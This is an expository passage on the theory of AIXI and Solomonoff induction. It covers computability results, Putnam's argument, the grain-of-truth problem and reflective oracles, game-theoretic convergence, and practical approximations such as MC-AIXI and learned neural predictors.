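Leike and Hutter classified the predictor and the agents on this scale. The entries for AIμ assume that μ is a full, computable distribution and that the discount function is computable. The entries for AIXI use the Bellman form of value. An ε-optimal agent falls short of the best value by at most ε.

| | Level |
|---|---|
| M's probability for a string | Approximable from below |
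| M's forecast of the next symbol | Limit computable |
| AIμ, exactly optimal | Limit computable |
| AIμ, ε-optimal | Computable |
| AIXI, exactly optimal | At most one level above limit computable |
| AIXI, ε-optimal | Limit computable |

A program could reach the level above limit computable only if it could also look up whether any given program stops.

When the environment μ is known, decision theory is close to computable, because an ε-optimal planner can ignore rewards beyond some horizon and search a finite tree. AIXI is harder to compute mainly because it replaces μ with the universal mixture ξ, whose forecasts are only limit computable.

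Choosing the best action adds another difficulty when two actions are equally good. Suppose Left and Right are both worth 0.5. After k steps of calculation, the estimate for Right is 0.5, and the estimate for Left is 0.5 + 1/k if k is even and 0.5 − 1/k if k is odd. Both estimates converge, but the leader changes at every step, so a program that always names the current leader never settles on an action. Either action would be fine, but no finite calculation reveals that they are tied. A forecaster who has to bet on probabilities faces the same problem, unlike one who only reports them.

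The program can settle on an action if it accepts a small loss. It keeps one action until that action's estimated value falls more than ε/2 below another's. Once the estimates have nearly converged, it never switches again. Leike notes that ε can shrink towards zero over time, at any computable rate. He uses such approximations to construct a limit-computable version of BayesExp that is still weakly asymptotically optimal.

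Leike's thesis states that exact AIXI is not limit computable, but it proves this only for Hutter's original one-line formula with a specially chosen prior, and for the optimal agent in one specially built environment from AIXI's class. For the Bellman form of AIXI, it proves only that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine is used.

With the one-line formula and that special prior, even ε-optimal agents are not limit computable. The formula doesn't count rewards in histories that later stop. Suppose an action makes the environment search for the next pair of twin primes before it gives each reward of 1. Each pair found raises the action's estimated value in the Bellman form, but the one-line formula gives the action a value of zero unless there are infinitely many pairs, and finding more pairs can't show whether there are.

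### Putnam's argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define a formal logic of induction, claiming that no method of induction can be both universal and computable. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam requires a method to eventually learn every computable pattern and to be computable itself.

For any computable predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor forecasts badly. At each step, a program can calculate the predictor's forecast and append a symbol to which the forecast gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is therefore computable, and the predictor's log loss is at least one bit at every step.

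When the construction is applied to Laplace's rule, the rule first gives a 1 a chance of 1/2, so one may append a 0. The chance of a 1 then falls to 1/3, so one appends a 1, and the chance returns to 1/2. Continuing in this way produces 0101…, a simple alternating pattern, yet the rule never gives the correct next symbol a chance above 1/2. A predictor that detects alternation would do better on this sequence, but the same construction produces another sequence that that predictor fails to predict.

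Solomonoff's predictor meets Putnam's first condition but fails the second. Sterkenburg presents Levin's wider class of hypotheses as an attempt to avoid the conflict between the two conditions, because the mixture ξ of the hypotheses in that class also belongs to the class, whereas the mixture of all computable distributions is not computable.

Sterkenburg generalises Putnam's argument to conclude that this attempt fails too, because a predictor uses ξ's forecasts, which are only limit computable. Putnam's construction, with a small tolerance for forecasts close to 1/2, uses them to build a limit-computable sequence that ξ never learns to predict. Another limit-computable predictor gets every symbol right, so Solomonoff's predictor is not universal among limit-computable predictors. Sterkenburg therefore holds that there is no universal prior that could justify induction, and that every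 prior expresses assumptions that suit only some circumstances.

Defenders of the theory have made much larger claims for it. Sterkenburg quotes the claim in Li and Vitányi's textbook that Solomonoff's proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. The defenders' best reply is that no computable predictor learns the sequence that defeats ξ either, because if one did, the sequence would be computable and ξ would learn it too. The bound on ξ's excess loss still holds against every method that a statistician could run.

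This bound covers statistical models with continuous parameters, such as a coin whose bias could be anything between 1/4 and 3/4, as well as lists of separate hypotheses. For each such model that meets certain computability conditions, Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, construct a single program, fed with random bits, that reproduces the model's probability for any data to within a factor of about 5.2. The total log loss of Solomonoff's M therefore exceeds the model's by at most a fixed number of bits, however much data there is.

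The reply makes Solomonoff's predictor a good standard for comparing methods, but it does not justify induction, because it gives no reason to expect that any computable method will succeed. Hutter's assumption that the environment is computable would give one. Sterkenburg finds this assumption hard to evaluate, and cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who quipped that as far as he knows, nature is not bound by the same computability limits as statisticians.

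### When the environment contains another AIXI

Leike uses a similar construction to prove that AIXI is not computable. If its policy were computable, there would be a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows this policy, and 1 forever after the first departure. AIXI's prior would give this environment some positive weight w. As AIXI followed its policy and received no reward, on-policy convergence would bring its expected reward towards zero. But departing would always be worth at least w, so AIXI would eventually depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

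Assuming that the truth is among the hypotheses is mild for a lone predictor. The class contains every computable distribution, and the forecasts converge even for a coin whose bias no program can compute. The assumption fails when one AIXI plays against another and sees the other's moves. If the first agent's class contained this environment, the environment's probabilities would sum to one and be approximable from below, which would make them computable. A program could then use them to compute the second agent's policy, which is impossible.

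A larger class does not automatically help, because the best policy for it is usually harder to compute than anything in the class. Game theorists had already met this difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game they know forever and choose best responses to their beliefs about each other. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, which here means that they give positive weight to the others' actual strategies. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about strategies in the class.

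Small classes with this property are easy to find. Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player receives 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect, and otherwise the defector receives 1 and the cooperator 0. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round, if it has one, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A player who is sure that the other will defect from round 10 does best to defect from round 9, if the discount factor is above 1/3. That strategy is in the class, and the class also contains a best response to any other beliefs about it. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But Leike notes that the class loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. A best response may then have to return to cooperation after a defection, which none of the original strategies does.

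In 1997 John Nachbar showed why larger classes are difficult. Matching pennies illustrates the problem. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both followed deterministic strategies and learned to predict each other, each could win every round, which is impossible. Nachbar proved that in a range of games, no class can meet all of the following conditions:

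- Players learn to predict each other.
- The class is closed under simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomised one gives at least some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

### Reflective oracles

Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used ideas from Paul Christiano to develop a way round these results, the reflective oracle, and the three described it in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives a program answers it could not compute. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program T print a 1 on input x with probability greater than p?", where T may also consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p.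 If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program will print a 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. A fixed answer of yes or no would be false. If the oracle answered yes with probability 0.6, the program would print a 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle should always have answered no. The only consistent oracle answers yes with probability 1/2. The program then prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the case in which the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

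*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) applies the idea to agents whose hypotheses are all the programs that can consult one reflective oracle. If a program sometimes runs forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so every hypothesis becomes a full distribution. A program that consults the oracle can compute the mixture of all these hypotheses, so the mixture is also one of the hypotheses.

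The best policy is also in the class, because the oracle can break ties between actions. To choose between Left and Right, the agent takes a program that prints a 1 with probability (V(Left) − V(Right) + 1)/2, where V is an action's value, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent goes Left. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random. AIXI could not settle such ties, but here either answer gives an optimal action.

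The class therefore contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. Nachbar's theorem does not apply to it because some of its strategies randomise in ways that no deterministic strategy in the class can imitate, which violates the theorem's condition on randomised strategies.

Leike also shows that a reflective oracle can be limit computable. His construction searches through tables of answers. At stage k, a table covers the first k questions, and its probabilities are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. The search runs the programs for k steps to check whether the table is consistent. If no consistent table extends the current one, the search goes back a stage. It can return to each stage only finitely often, so the answers eventually stop changing.

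### Convergence to equilibrium

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) credit the 2016 paper with the first solution, but say that it did not fully formulate or prove the version Kalai and Lehrer posed. They supply that proof and extend reflective oracles beyond two symbols. The results depend on whether the players know the game.

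| Players | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Known and repeated forever | Play approaches a Nash equilibrium |
| Bayesian | Unknown | Play may never approach an equilibrium |
| Thompson samplers | Unknown, any computable game | Each player's chance of playing within ε of a best response approaches 1 |

Leike illustrates the second row with matching pennies. One player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds, though the second could win them all by playing the opposite of the pattern. Dogmatic priors can keep both players from changing strategy by making them expect any change to end all reward, which they can believe only because they don't know that the game is matching pennies.

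Two Thompson samplers would eventually choose heads and tails about equally often. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, the theorem does not guarantee cooperation, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. It also does not guarantee good play in situations the players never reach.

All these results assume that every player consults the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can break ties and complete unfinished programs in different ways, so players who share one have in effect agreed in advance on how to do both. The theorems show that such consistent beliefs exist, but not how independently built agents would come to share them.

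### From AIXI to programs that run

Hutter's first computable version of AIXI was AIXItl. It considers all programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle and output an action and an estimate of their own future reward. Before it starts acting, it searches for formal proofs that these programs never overestimate their reward, and keeps only the programs for which it finds one. In each cycle, it runs the remaining programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

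Hutter describes AIXItl as effectively more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits on time t and length l. This ranking covers only agents with a proof that they never overestimate their future reward. The computation time per cycle is of the order t · 2ˡ. If t steps take a microsecond and l is 100, one cycle takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

Monte Carlo AIXI, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, approximates both prediction and action and runs on an ordinary computer. Its hypotheses are trees that forecast the next bit from the last few bits. There are 458,330 such trees with up to five bits of context, but context tree weighting averages over all of them by updating only six nodes per bit. To plan, the agent samples possible futures at random instead of working through the whole expectimax tree. It learned to play small games, including a version of Pac-Man in which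 it saw only part of the maze. However, its hypothesis class is much narrower than the class of all programs, since short trees cannot represent the digits of π.

### Learned predictors and rare environments

More recent approximations use neural networks. A network that reached the minimum average log loss over sequences from many sources would make the same forecasts as the Bayesian mixture of those sources. In 2024 Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences generated by programs with limited length and running time, as a step towards Solomonoff's predictor.

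Real training stops short of the minimum. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate what this costs in prediction. Let η be the number of bits by which the learned predictor's total log loss exceeds the ideal mixture's, averaged over sequences from the mixture. In an environment with weight w, the learned predictor's total squared error is at most

1.10 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

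For the ideal mixture, the corresponding bound is ln(1/w). With η = 0.01 bits, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Weight of the environment | Ideal mixture | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 1/1,024 | 6.9 | 22 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 13.9 | 11,500 |

Under a universal prior, an environment of complexity K has a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so the second term grows like η · 2ᴷ. Li and Teng prove that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose a sequence starts with a string that has a probability of one in a million under the mixture, and the learned predictor forecasts 1/2 for each of the next 10,000 bits. These forecasts raise the average loss by at most 0.01 bits because the string is so rare, but they add 5,000 to the squared error in the environment that always produces the sequence.

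The weighted average of the extra error across environments is only proportional to η. If each environment is at most C times as likely in use as in training, the error is of the order log C + C · η. This supports adding synthetic examples of important but rare tasks to the training data. A predictor trained on a finite sample may give unseen events zero probability, which can make its expected log loss infinite. Li and Teng therefore use a weaker measure of accuracy for that case.

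Their theorems do not cover action. An agent that plans with a learned predictor partly determines which histories occur, and a new policy may lead it to histories that were very rare in training. A small average loss then guarantees little about the forecasts the agent uses to make its next choices.

### Predicting in a reasonable time

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys a different route to Solomonoff-style prediction, through programs that are both short and fast. The basic problem is to determine whether some program of at most s bits prints a given string within t steps. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, this is computable, because one can run every such program for t steps. But the number of programs doubles with every extra bit, and it is not known whether an efficient method exists.

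An efficient method for recognising strings with short, fast programs would help with prediction because, as in Solomonoff's prior, a description of n bits corresponds to a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose the shortest fast program for a string followed by a 1 has 40 bits, and the shortest for the same string followed by a 0 has 43. The odds would then be about 8 to 1 that the next bit is a 1. Recognising that a string has a short program does not provide the program, and a learner needs something it can predict with. Goldberg and colleagues nevertheless report many results in which a procedure that only separates structured strings from random ones is enough to construct a learner.

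If standard conjectures in cryptography are true, these learning tasks have no efficient solution in full generality, though more restricted versions may have one. A secure pseudorandom generator turns a short secret key into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. If the generator and its key together take 1,000 bits to describe, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 1,386 errors on the string, however long it is. But any efficient predictor would get about half of the first million bits wrong.
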